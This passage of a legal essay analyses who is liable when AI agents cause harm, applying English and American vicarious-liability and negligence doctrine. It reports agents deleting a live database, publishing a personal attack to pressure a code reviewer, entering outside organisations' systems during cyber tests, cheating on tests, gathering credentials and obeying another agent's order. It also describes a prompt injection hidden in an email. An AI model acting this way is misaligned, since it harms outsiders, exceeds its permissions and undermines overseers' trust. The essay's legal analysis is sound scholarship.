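The developer still faces a different risk because all the deployers share its model. A harbour board whose driver makes a mistake has one accident to pay for, whereas a bad update could burst pipes in all thousand buildings on the same cold night. Holding the developer liable alongside every deployer would give it a strong reason to test updates, but it would also produce many claims at once, which is the kind of risk insurers like least. Scale alone shouldn't excuse the developer, since a large employer is liable for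 all its drivers, but a court should be slow to treat every sale of access to a model as the loan of a worker.

A human worker can also refuse an instruction. If the stevedores had told the driver to swing a load over a crowd, he might well have refused, and his judgment would have protected people whichever firm employed him. An AI agent's refusals come mostly from its training and the developer's baseline rules, so this safeguard depends mostly on the developer. The developer therefore has more control over what its agent will agree to do than a lender of workers had over what they would agree to do.

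Requiring the driver's consent protected him from acquiring a new employer without his knowledge. Software needs no such protection, so a court could drop this requirement. That would remove one reason for making a transfer so difficult, but the reasons that concern the victim would remain. The developer should still have to prove that the deployer could actually control the agent, which would be hard if the developer had hidden the agent's steps. Mukherjee and Chang argue, on a related point about causation, that a developer whose design hides the work of sub-agents (agents that another agent starts by itself) cannot blame the user for failing to step in.

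### Shared work or a second wallet

Dual liability would give the shopkeeper a second party to collect his £100,000 from, but would not increase the total. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) quotes the American rule that someone who is vicariously liable owes the wrongdoer's entire share of the responsibility. A developer held liable as a second employer could therefore have to pay for everything the agent did wrong, even if the manager had made most of the decisions. That makes it tempting to bring in the developer whenever the manager has no money.

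Dual liability is justified when the claimant can make a case against each party without mentioning the other's finances. For the developer, the claimant would have to show that it continued to take part in running this particular agent, had a practical way to prevent this kind of act, and earned money from the work itself, not only from selling access to a model. One way to test the argument is to imagine that the manager is rich and fully insured. If nobody would then call the developer an employer, the argument probably depends on who can pay.

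English courts have mostly resisted that temptation. Ability to pay is one of the traditional reasons for vicarious liability, but Lord Reed said in *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016) that it is unlikely to matter on its own in most cases. In *Burger*, Lord Justice Bean agreed that Wetherspoon was not liable, but did so "with regret", because a man with a serious injury and a good claim would get nothing.

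The contract in that case required Risk Solutions to carry public liability insurance and give Wetherspoon a certificate every year, but Burger still had no valid policy to claim on. Many deployers of AI agents will be small companies, and some will have failed by the time a claim reaches court. Compulsory insurance for businesses that let agents control buildings or vehicles would protect victims more reliably than treating the developer as an employer when it had no part in the work.

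## Deciding whether the harmful act belonged to the agent's task

Once a court has decided which business most resembles the agent's employer, the claimant must still show that the harmful act belonged to the agent's task, because an employer is liable only for wrongs that belong to the job. If the caretaker burns down his own neighbour's shed on his day off, neither the agency nor the building manager has to pay for it. Judges developed this rule for people, who have private lives and grudges, and it is less clear how it applies to software, which has neither.

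### The elder and his friend

Burrows restated the English test in *BXB*, a case about a rape by a Jehovah's Witness elder, Mark Sewell. The victim, Mrs B, and her husband began attending services in 1984 and became close friends of Sewell and his wife. In late 1989 Sewell began drinking heavily and flirting with Mrs B. She spoke to his father, also an elder, who told her that Sewell was depressed and needed love and support. On 30 April 1990 the two couples went out evangelising and then returned to the Sewells' house. Mrs B went to talk to Sewell in a back room, hoping to persuade him to see the elders about his depression, and he raped her.

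The trial judge held the organisation liable and awarded £62,000. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the rape was not closely enough connected with what Sewell had authority to do as an elder. He was at home and was not doing an elder's work, and Mrs B had gone into the room as his friend. She would have ended the friendship earlier if he had not been an elder, but that causal link is not enough to make the organisation liable.

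Her barrister argued that Sewell never took off his "metaphorical uniform" when he was with members of the congregation. In the judgment published by The National Archives, Burrows replied that, on that argument, the organisation would be liable if Sewell had crashed while driving the family to the airport for a holiday.

The employee's motive can matter too. In *Morrison* (2020), an internal auditor at a supermarket company was assigned to send payroll data to the external auditors. He did so, but also put the data online in revenge for disciplinary proceedings. The company was not liable to the staff whose details he published. In *Mohamud* (2016), by contrast, an employer was liable when an employee at its petrol station racially abused a customer, followed him to his car and beat him.

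An employer can still be liable when the employee had a bad motive. In *Bethel v AG of the Bahamas* (2026), an immigration officer took a woman into his custody, drove her to restaurants and liquor stores, then detained her overnight at his home and raped her. Millar, a pupil barrister, explains that the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, applied *BXB* and held the officer's employers liable. The officer had purported to use his official power to detain her throughout, the two had no other relationship, and the long drive did not break the connection between his job and the rape.

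To decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment, American courts distinguish a detour from a frolic. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way to buy lunch is on a detour, and his employer is liable if he hits a cyclist. If he takes the van to the coast for the weekend, he is on a frolic and the employer is not liable. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, the employer is not liable if the act was part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This test is awkward to apply to software because it refers to the employee's intention.

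### Four questions for the log

Yao has worked out a procedure for AI agents. It uses the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and outputs. The court looks at the particular step that did the harm, rather than labelling the whole incident, and asks four questions:

1. Did a person set a goal?
2. Does a chain of stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
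3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if nobody can undo it, or if it affects outsiders, has legal consequences or reaches beyond the user's ordinary environment.

If the chain exists, the step was a means to the user's goal, even if the user would have hated it, and Yao applies the control test. If there is no chain, or the agent adopted a new final aim without anyone asking the user, the agent has drifted, and Yao treats the drift as a frolic. An agent that crosses a high-risk boundary should have asked for confirmation first, but the crossing does not determine whether the step was a means to the user's goal or drift.

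| Question | Burst pipe | Attack on the software maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Human goal? | Yes. The tenant wanted a lower heating bill | Yes. The operator wanted the agent to find bugs, submit fixes and blog |
| Chain to the harmful step? | Yes. Turning off frost protection saves fuel | Arguable. The post may have been a way to get the code accepted |
| Within permissions? | Yes. The manager let the agent change every setting | Mostly. The operator let it publish, but had not approved a personal attack |
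| High-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes. It endangered other people's property | Yes. It published claims about a named person that no human had read |

The burst pipe is an easy case. Turning off the frost protection was a careless way of doing what the tenant had asked, so it belonged to the task under either country's test. That would be true even if the manager's system prompt had told the agent to leave frost protection alone. Such an instruction would change the answer about permissions, but an employer is liable even for methods it has forbidden, as in the 1697 fire case.

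It is less clear whether the attack post belonged to the agent's task. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it responded to a rejection of its code by attacking the person who had rejected it. But Scott Shambaugh, who rejected the code, writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post tried to shame him into accepting it. If he is right, the post was a way of carrying out the agent's task of getting code into software projects. That looks more like the case of the man at the petrol station, who dealt with a customer in an appalling way, than that of the auditor with a grudge against his own employer.

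The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the anonymous operator called the project a "social experiment". He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from different companies. He was therefore both deployer and user, and held the permissions to publish, while the model companies controlled only their own models.

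### Agents that deleted a database and entered other companies' systems

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers cannot operate without it. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it had a problem with its credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem.

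Several companies affected what the agent could do. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor built the agent around it. PocketOS used the agent on a machine that also held an access token for its hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token covered everything in PocketOS's account, far more than the job needed, and Railway's set-up process made this the easiest kind of token to create. Railway also carried out such deletions immediately. It has since recovered the data and introduced a 48-hour delay.

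As Abdelwahab writes, the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", but that does not make the deletion a frolic. The agent was trying to finish the job it had, though it did so very badly. It also matters little that PocketOS had apparently not given it the token for that job. A caretaker who finds a master key in a drawer and uses it to deal with a leak is still at work, even if he should have left the key alone.

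The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July are closer to assigned work carried out against the wrong target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional company's network as an exercise and had told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment. Anthropic set the task and ran the models without their usual safeguards. The three organisations had not given anyone permission.

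The models kept to the task and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Like the tree surgeon who cut down the neighbour's apple tree, they did their assigned job in the wrong place. One older model carried on after writing in its reasoning that a target was real, while the newest model stopped. Carrying on makes the conduct worse but no less connected with the task.

The OpenAI incident is harder to classify. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's agents entered the systems of the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face without Hugging Face's permission. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It had not given the agents direct internet access and meant them to work separately, but it had also reduced their safeguards, and its monitoring of their written reasoning was not running on these tests.

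On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a more mixed account. Much of the activity came from agents trying to cheat by looking for answers, which is a forbidden means to an assigned goal. But some agents stopped working towards their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Other agents declined to take part.

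Under Yao's procedure, an agent looking for test answers was still doing its task, while one that collected credentials for the group may have drifted from it. Hugging Face could then have different kinds of claim against the same company for different parts of the intrusion. It would be hard to explain to Hugging Face why that distinction should matter.

### Whether drift frees anyone

Yao argues that a drifting agent is on a "computational frolic", which ends the user's vicarious liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The main example, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, although the user never asked it to. The user is the victim in that case, so nobody would want to hold them liable. The example is therefore a poor guide to what should happen when an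 agent drifts and hurts a stranger.

In one passage, Yao defines drift broadly enough to include any agent that starts unvetted tool calls without checking with the user. That would cover both the heating agent and the one at PocketOS. The narrower definition in the four questions is better, because under the broad one almost anything harmful that an agent did unsupervised would be a frolic, and a deployer could improve its legal position by removing the approval step.

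Even on the narrow definition, the comparison with a frolic is weak. The driver who takes the van to the coast is pursuing his own pleasure, and the person he injures can sue him, whereas an AI agent has no private life and cannot be sued. Anthropic saw no evidence in its incidents of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". The group-minded agents at OpenAI come closest, but OpenAI partly traces their behaviour to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating and apparently taught cooperation that spread to situations where it was not wanted. That history weakens the comparison, because an employer could hardly call a driver's detour a frolic if it had rewarded earlier ones.

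"Its own ends" could instead mean any end that no person gave the agent. This definition is workable, but it would give deployers their best defence when their agents malfunctioned most badly. It would also free the wrong party from liability in the burst-pipe case. The tenant was never likely to count as the agent's employer, so the defence would mainly help the manager. When one person is both deployer and user, as with the coding agent, it would free the person who gave the agent its accounts. Yao would instead make that operator's liability depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

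An agent's drift from its task looks more like a risk of running agents. Abdelwahab observes that agents' actions are less closely tied to their instructions than a human's are. After the two disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told businesses that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A business that saves wages by using an agent can expect it to depart from its task occasionally, and can insure against that. California has already moved in this direction. Yao notes that a state statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence.

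A defendant in England would have a good answer to the argument that an agent's drift from its task is a business risk. In *BXB*, Lord Burrows criticised the lower courts for relying on the risk the organisation had created when they should have been deciding whether the relationship resembled employment. Business risk is likewise only a reason for the rule here, and the claimant still has to show a close connection between the harmful act and the agent's task.

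The connection is easiest to show when the agent caused the harm using powers it was given for its task. The immigration officer acted entirely for his own purposes, but he used the power to detain people that came with his job. If a heating agent damages a building through the heating controls, the manager should be liable even if nobody can reconstruct why it did so. If the agent instead got into a stranger's bank account in another city, using access that nobody had given it, the only link to its task might be that it was running on the manager's account at the time. That resembles Sewell's imaginary drive to the airport, and an English court could well find no close connection. The stranger would then have to show that the manager or developer was directly liable.

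The claimant could reply that an AI agent, unlike Sewell, is never off duty. Sewell had a cleaning business, a car and friends, whereas the heating agent exists only to run the heating. The reply has some force, and a court might presume that whatever the agent does is part of its work. But if nothing could rebut that presumption, the close-connection test would have no effect, and the deployer would be liable simply because it had switched the agent on.

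### When a stranger's instructions take over

Prompt injection can also take an agent outside its task. Yao's procedure would probably classify this as drift too, since no chain connects the user's goal to the harm. But the agent is then pursuing a stranger's goal, so comparing it with a deceived employee is more useful than asking whether it was on a frolic.

Suppose the heating agent reads tenants' emails, and one contains hidden text saying that engineers are testing the boilers and frost protection must go off tonight. A caretaker who was told the same thing in a hoax phone call would still be doing his job when he went to turn it off, and his employer would be liable if a reasonable caretaker would have called the manager first. The same should be true of the agent, because reading messages from outsiders was part of its work, the harm came through controls it had for that work, and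 the manager chose to give it both.

The case is different if the stranger steals the manager's password and operates the heating himself. This is like taking the caretaker's keys, where the caretaker has done nothing. The manager may have been careless about security, but that would be its own fault, not its agent's.

Many real cases will fall between the hoax call and the stolen keys, because software receives information and orders through the same channel. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent recognised in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on the company's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. A human employee who took orders from a colleague with no authority to give them would still be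 at work, even though he was doing his job badly.

A manager might rely on *Morrison* if the stranger who wrote the hidden instruction was trying to hurt the manager. But in *Morrison* the employee had the grudge. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction has no grudge, and the stranger never worked for the manager.

### When the log is missing or one-sided

These arguments all depend on records that the claimant will often lack. The evidence in the 2026 incidents was incomplete in several ways.

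- The operator of the coding agent deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Because he had switched between models, Shambaugh pointed out, "No one company had the full picture" of what the agent was doing.
- Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was behind them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. It had a detailed log from the victim's side only.
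- Of the three organisations whose systems Claude entered, Anthropic had managed to reach two, and neither had noticed. They learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic read its own transcripts and told them.
- PocketOS and Railway both published accounts of the deletion. When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported the recovery, Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement.

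A claimant normally has to prove every part of the claim. Yao proposes shifting the burden of proof when logs are missing, but that shift should not extend to proving whose agent did the harm. Before OpenAI came forward, it would have been absurd to make every AI company prove that its models had not attacked Hugging Face. The claimant needs some outside evidence, such as an account name or a network record, to link the agent to a company, as the jacket linked the courier to his company in *Hollis*.

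Once the claimant has shown whose agent it was, the party that controlled the logging should have to prove that the act was outside the agent's task. That party chose what to record, and most things an agent does are connected to its task in some way. The rule should not apply to someone like the tenant, who never had the logs.

The reason records are missing should also matter. If a deployer deletes records after learning of a complaint, a court can reasonably infer that the records would have hurt its case. A court could draw that inference against the operator of the coding agent, and his anonymous statement would be a poor substitute for the log. If a deployer never kept adequate records, nobody knows what they would have shown, so the better response is to shift the burden of proof to the deployer without assuming that the records would have hurt its case. Yao would also treat poor logging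 as evidence of a defective design.

A complete log can still be one-sided if the defendant chooses which parts to release. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and said it was discussing an outside review in which METR, an independent evaluator, would see every transcript. A court should want the claimant's expert to have at least that much access. The expert should rely on the logged commands more than on the model's written reasoning, and hardly at all on the "confession" in Crane's title.

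In the burst-pipe case, the surviving log might contain only the tenant's request and the 10 p.m. command to turn off the frost protection. The manager could suggest that a fault or an intruder caused the command. If the manager had no evidence of either, the court should find that the agent turned off the protection to cut the heating bill.

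## Reaching each party through its own duties

Whether turning off the frost protection was part of the agent's task matters only if a court will treat the agent like an employee. In the United States, Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, opposes that idea. She regards an AI agent as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and the legal agent of neither, as Mik explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). On her view, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's, an AI agent is a tool, and a stranger hurt by it must show that someone who made it, set it up or used it did something wrong.

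The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes among the companies in the supply chain. A third party who is harmed usually has no contract with any of them, so must claim in negligence or product liability. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have, and thereby caused them a foreseeable kind of loss.

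### What a developer can foresee

A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model can argue that it did not foresee anyone connecting the model to a boiler. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable uses, and that any one use is hard to foresee when a model has so many uses. The developer of a narrow product is more exposed to liability. For example, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that radiologists would have trouble spotting them and that the errors would cause harm.

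By that reasoning, a company that sells a heating agent has to consider the risk of frost, but the company that supplied the underlying model probably does not.

Greater autonomy tends to strengthen the case for holding the developer liable. The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that a developer's exposure grows as its system can do more without human input. But the exception could leave the rule with little effect, because the most autonomous agents are often general-purpose ones, whose particular acts are hardest to foresee. The Taskforce also accepts, as A&O Shearman notes, that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher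 levels of autonomy unless tort law develops.

Much will depend on how a court describes what happened, because English law does not require a defendant to foresee the exact accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy playing with one was severely burned in an explosion. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the defendant was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

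No developer could have foreseen that its agent would turn off frost protection in this particular building. But a developer would find it much harder to claim that nobody could foresee an agent taking a dangerous short cut, after a year in which a coding agent deleted a live database and test agents broke into other companies' systems. Every published incident weakens that defence for later developers. The shopkeeper would still have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and a model supplier can answer that it cannot write a rule for every piece of equipment its customers might connect.

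### Updates, misuse and the builder in the middle

Control matters early in a negligence claim, when the court decides whether the developer owed a duty at all. The Taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to address risks of harm. It relies on *Tulip Trading* (2023), a case about allegedly stolen cryptocurrency. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the developers of the currency's software owed duties to the owners, because they exercised "positive" control by correcting the code.

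Although this seems to give developers a reason not to send out updates, A&O Shearman thinks they will worry more about leaving a known fault unfixed, since that makes an accident more likely and may breach a duty they turn out to owe anyway. That seems right for any developer that still has customers.

If a bad actor misuses an AI system, the Taskforce would not usually expect the developer or deployer to be liable. It makes an exception where the system was plainly dangerous, or where the company had the power to prevent the misuse and ought to have done so. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. It also notes that English courts have been willing to hear ambitious claims of this type. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a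 shipbroker owed a duty of care when it sold a ship for scrap, knowing that the ship would probably end up in a Bangladeshi yard with dangerous working practices.

"Power to prevent" is very close to the right of control. A developer that has published its model's weights no longer has that power, so a claimant would have to show that publishing them was itself careless.

The Taskforce's approach is hardest on the company that builds a product on somebody else's model. A&O Shearman describes application developers and deployers as the "squeezed middle". Suppose the company that built the heating agent has to pay the shopkeeper £100,000, and its contract with the model's developer caps claims at £5,000. It must pay the other £95,000 itself, even if the model partly caused the harm. It can try to exclude liability in its contracts with customers, but the shopkeeper never signed one.

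### Showing what a different setting would have done

The shopkeeper must also prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the damage, usually by showing that the pipe would not have burst without it. This can be hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct the software's reasoning, especially if nobody kept the records.

The Taskforce suggests several ways round the difficulty. A court may draw inferences from missing records, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant's poor record-keeping caused the uncertainty. Experts can also run simulations with different inputs or guardrails, which is an advantage over cases about human workers, whose decisions can't be rerun under identical conditions. An expert could give the heating agent the tenant's request repeatedly, with one sentence added to the system prompt telling it to leave frost protection on. If the agent left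 it on in 95 runs out of 100, the manager could hardly argue that the sentence would have made no difference. The test's reliability depends on how closely it matches the original system, so it needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of the trial.

English courts have occasionally relaxed the test for causation when no one could prove who caused the harm. In *Fairchild* (2002), no one could tell scientifically which exposure had caused the claimants' disease, so the claimants only had to show that each defendant had materially increased the risk. Courts have so far applied this approach only to personal injury, not to property losses such as ruined stock.

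### Defective software

Product liability does not require carelessness. The claimant must prove that a product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

In England this route is narrow. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers an AI-enabled fridge but probably not a standalone AI system, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats pure software. The Act also covers property damage only if the property is private. The shopkeeper's claim therefore fails because his stock is commercial, and probably also because the agent is software.

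The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as an open-source agent that a hobbyist gives away.

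A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court looks at all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after it is sold, and how it may interact with other products. A heating agent that lets pipes freeze to save money seems plainly defective. A general-purpose model that does the same after a customer has given it control of the boiler is a harder case, because it is difficult to say how much safety anyone may expect from a product with no particular purpose.

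The directive also defines "manufacturer" broadly. The term covers a business that develops a product for its own use and one that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on a product. The building manager could qualify on either ground if it built the heating agent on a rented model. If it only adjusted the settings of a finished agent, it probably would not qualify, unless the change was substantial and outside the original manufacturer's control. Courts have yet to decide whether writing a system prompt is closer to building an agent or to adjusting its settings. The supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product, so a claimant might be able to hold the model's developer liable too.

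Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. Like the farm owner who lived abroad, a manufacturer that can supply updates has control even if it never supplies them.

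A developer can control the product without having any say over what the agent does in a particular boiler room. If an update makes a customer's old system prompt dangerous, that control helps the claimant, because the developer cannot defend itself by saying the product was safe when it first went on sale. The claimant would still have to show that the updated product was defective.

The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the court can presume either one if the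 claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

The presumption about safety rules will be of limited use at first because the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and for some AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to Clyde & Co. Manufacturers in most countries can also rely on a "development risk" defence by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer would surely try this defence for behaviour that nobody had seen before, but it would have to explain why its own tests could not have found that behaviour.

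The directive would not cover the shopkeeper's losses even if the building were in Berlin, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A tenant could claim for furniture that the water ruined.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped the shopkeeper. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, and later withdrew it. Outside product liability, someone in the shopkeeper's position must therefore rely on national negligence law and whatever help the courts give when evidence is missing.

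### How the deployer chose, set up and watched the agent

The manager can be careless in three ways. It may choose an unsuitable agent, set it up badly or fail to watch it.

The Taskforce thinks a professional who chooses an AI system without properly checking it is likely to be in breach of duty, particularly if the system is new or its provider is untested. A professional should also understand the system well enough to use it for other people, and is likely to be negligent if nobody oversees its output. Managing a block of flats is less demanding than practising medicine, but a reasonable manager would at least ask whether anyone had used the agent through a winter.

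The shopkeeper's strongest argument concerns how the manager set up the agent, since removing one permission would have been easy and every building manager knows that frost can burst pipes. The shopkeeper can also argue that the manager failed to monitor the agent, because there was no overnight alert. Lee and colleagues recommend that defendants keep evidence of access controls, approval gates, testing and the configuration in force at the time, because such records can distinguish a reasonably supervised agent from an unmanaged one, but here they would count against the manager.

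All three complaints are about control, because a business cannot be careless with a setting it had no power over. Under the control test, a right to control the agent makes the business look like an employer even if it never used that right, and it then pays for the agent's mistakes however careful it was. In negligence, an unused right counts only if a reasonable business would have used it. The manager would have a decent defence if it had locked the frost protection and a hidden fault had let the agent bypass the lock.

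Negligence readily covers physical damage, such as soaked stock, but it usually does not cover purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. If the agent had only messaged the shop's customers to say that the building was closed, the shopkeeper would find it much harder to recover the lost sales.

### When the output is the company's own statement

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false summaries that its AI had placed above search results. The court rejected Google's arguments that users could check for themselves and that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. It described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). Because the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, it did not have to decide whether software can commit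 a wrong.

The court's phrase is about integration more than control. The court considered whose business the output belonged to, much as Denning did with the newspaper reporter's work. Google both developed the AI and published its answers, so the ruling does not show which role mattered. If a restaurant guide had shown its readers summaries from another company's model, the same reasoning would suggest that the guide was liable.

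The Taskforce would probably agree on that, since it thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to a chatbot's users. It gives more weight to warnings than the German court does, and thinks a provider is less likely to count as the maker of the statement if it clearly labels output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it. The German approach is fairer to a defamed stranger, because a warning to readers doesn't help the person they are reading about. Schneier mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

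Schneier, a security technologist, would go further and have the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Like Lim and Morgan, he worries that companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing people with software. DeMott rejects the legal label "agent" for AI systems, but in cases like this one the defendant is the deployer under either view.

The ruling does little to help the shopkeeper. The heating agent gave him no false information, so a court would have to extend the reasoning from a company's words to its acts. That would be a large step, because it would in effect make the manager vicariously liable for the agent's conduct, even if the manager had not been careless and no employee had caused the harm.

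### What the user asked for and what the user ignored

A user can be careless in what they tell an agent to do. For example, telling an agent that can reach a whole building's heating to "turn off everything you can reach" is careless. Asking it to lower a bill is not careless, unless the user has reason to expect that the agent will do something dangerous.

The Taskforce discusses ignored warnings under contributory negligence, which reduces the damages of someone who was partly to blame for their own loss. Pinsent Masons gives the examples of a user who disregards a system's instructions and warnings, or who does not step in when errors first appear. Such conduct could have reduced any claim by the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos, but it is no defence against the shopkeeper, who ignored no warnings.

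A user who ignores a warning is liable to a stranger who is hurt only if ignoring it breached the user's own duty to the stranger. Suppose the tenant had seen a message that the agent was about to turn off frost protection for the whole block, with a question asking whether to go ahead. A tenant who tapped "yes" on a freezing night would be at real risk of liability, as would one who left a bath running. The actual message, that the agent had "optimised" the heating, did not warn the tenant of any danger.

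Under this approach, liability depends on what each party knew as well as what it controlled. A user who could have stopped the agent is liable only if a reasonable person seeing the same screen would have stopped it. A deployer cannot shift the risk to users simply by asking them to approve everything, because a reasonable person who has approved forty harmless steps may well approve the next without reading it.

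### The defence that the machine did it

California's AB 316, signed on 13 October 2025, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. As Lee and colleagues explain, it does not create strict liability, and defendants may still raise any other defence and bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a Californian version of the burst-pipe case, the manager could not argue that the agent had decided on its own to turn off the protection. It could still argue that no reasonable manager would have expected this, that the pipe was already cracked, or that the developer's update was to blame. The first of these arguments is nearly the forbidden defence, but a defendant who argues foreseeability has to discuss what people knew and did, which exposes its own choices to scrutiny.

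AB 316 covers everyone who made, changed or used the AI, regardless of how much control they had. It only removes a defence. Defendants can still object that software cannot commit a tort, because that objection concerns something missing from the claimant's own case.

A paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics tries to close the gap with a theory of intention. Its authors, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, call an AI system a "phantom agent", because it acts in ways that affect people's rights while the law does not recognise it as responsible for anything. Lee and colleagues summarise the argument. Courts already infer intention from conduct and impute it to companies, which have no minds, so they can attribute an AI system's conduct to people and organisations without making the system a legal person. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat what an AI did as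 intentional for a particular legal rule:

- how far the system went beyond what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal across obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct
- where it was in use, and whether vulnerable people were using it

No court has adopted these five factors as a test. They would help most with rules that require intention, such as deceit, where the Taskforce insists on a human state of mind. They are less help in choosing a defendant, because they describe the system or its setting and don't compare the developer's power with the deployer's. Even if a court found the heating agent's conduct intentional, it would still have to decide who is liable. The first factor is roughly the control test in reverse, since it measures what the human did not direct.

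American courts have let some claims go ahead without a theory of AI intention. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida dismissed some claims but let others proceed. The surviving allegations concerned the product's design and humanlike features, what the defendants could foresee, and the part each had played.

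### Acts for which nobody may be liable

The Trump administration wants to rely on law of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

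A sensible argument for this is that a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent the ones no regulator has thought of, and it usually knows more about its own product than a regulator does. But the argument works only if the company would have to pay. Eastland found legal experts doubtful that it would, because there are few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be, and because both developer and user shape what a model does.

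Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and yet "no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), gives hacking as the clearest example. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when nobody asked the agent to break in.

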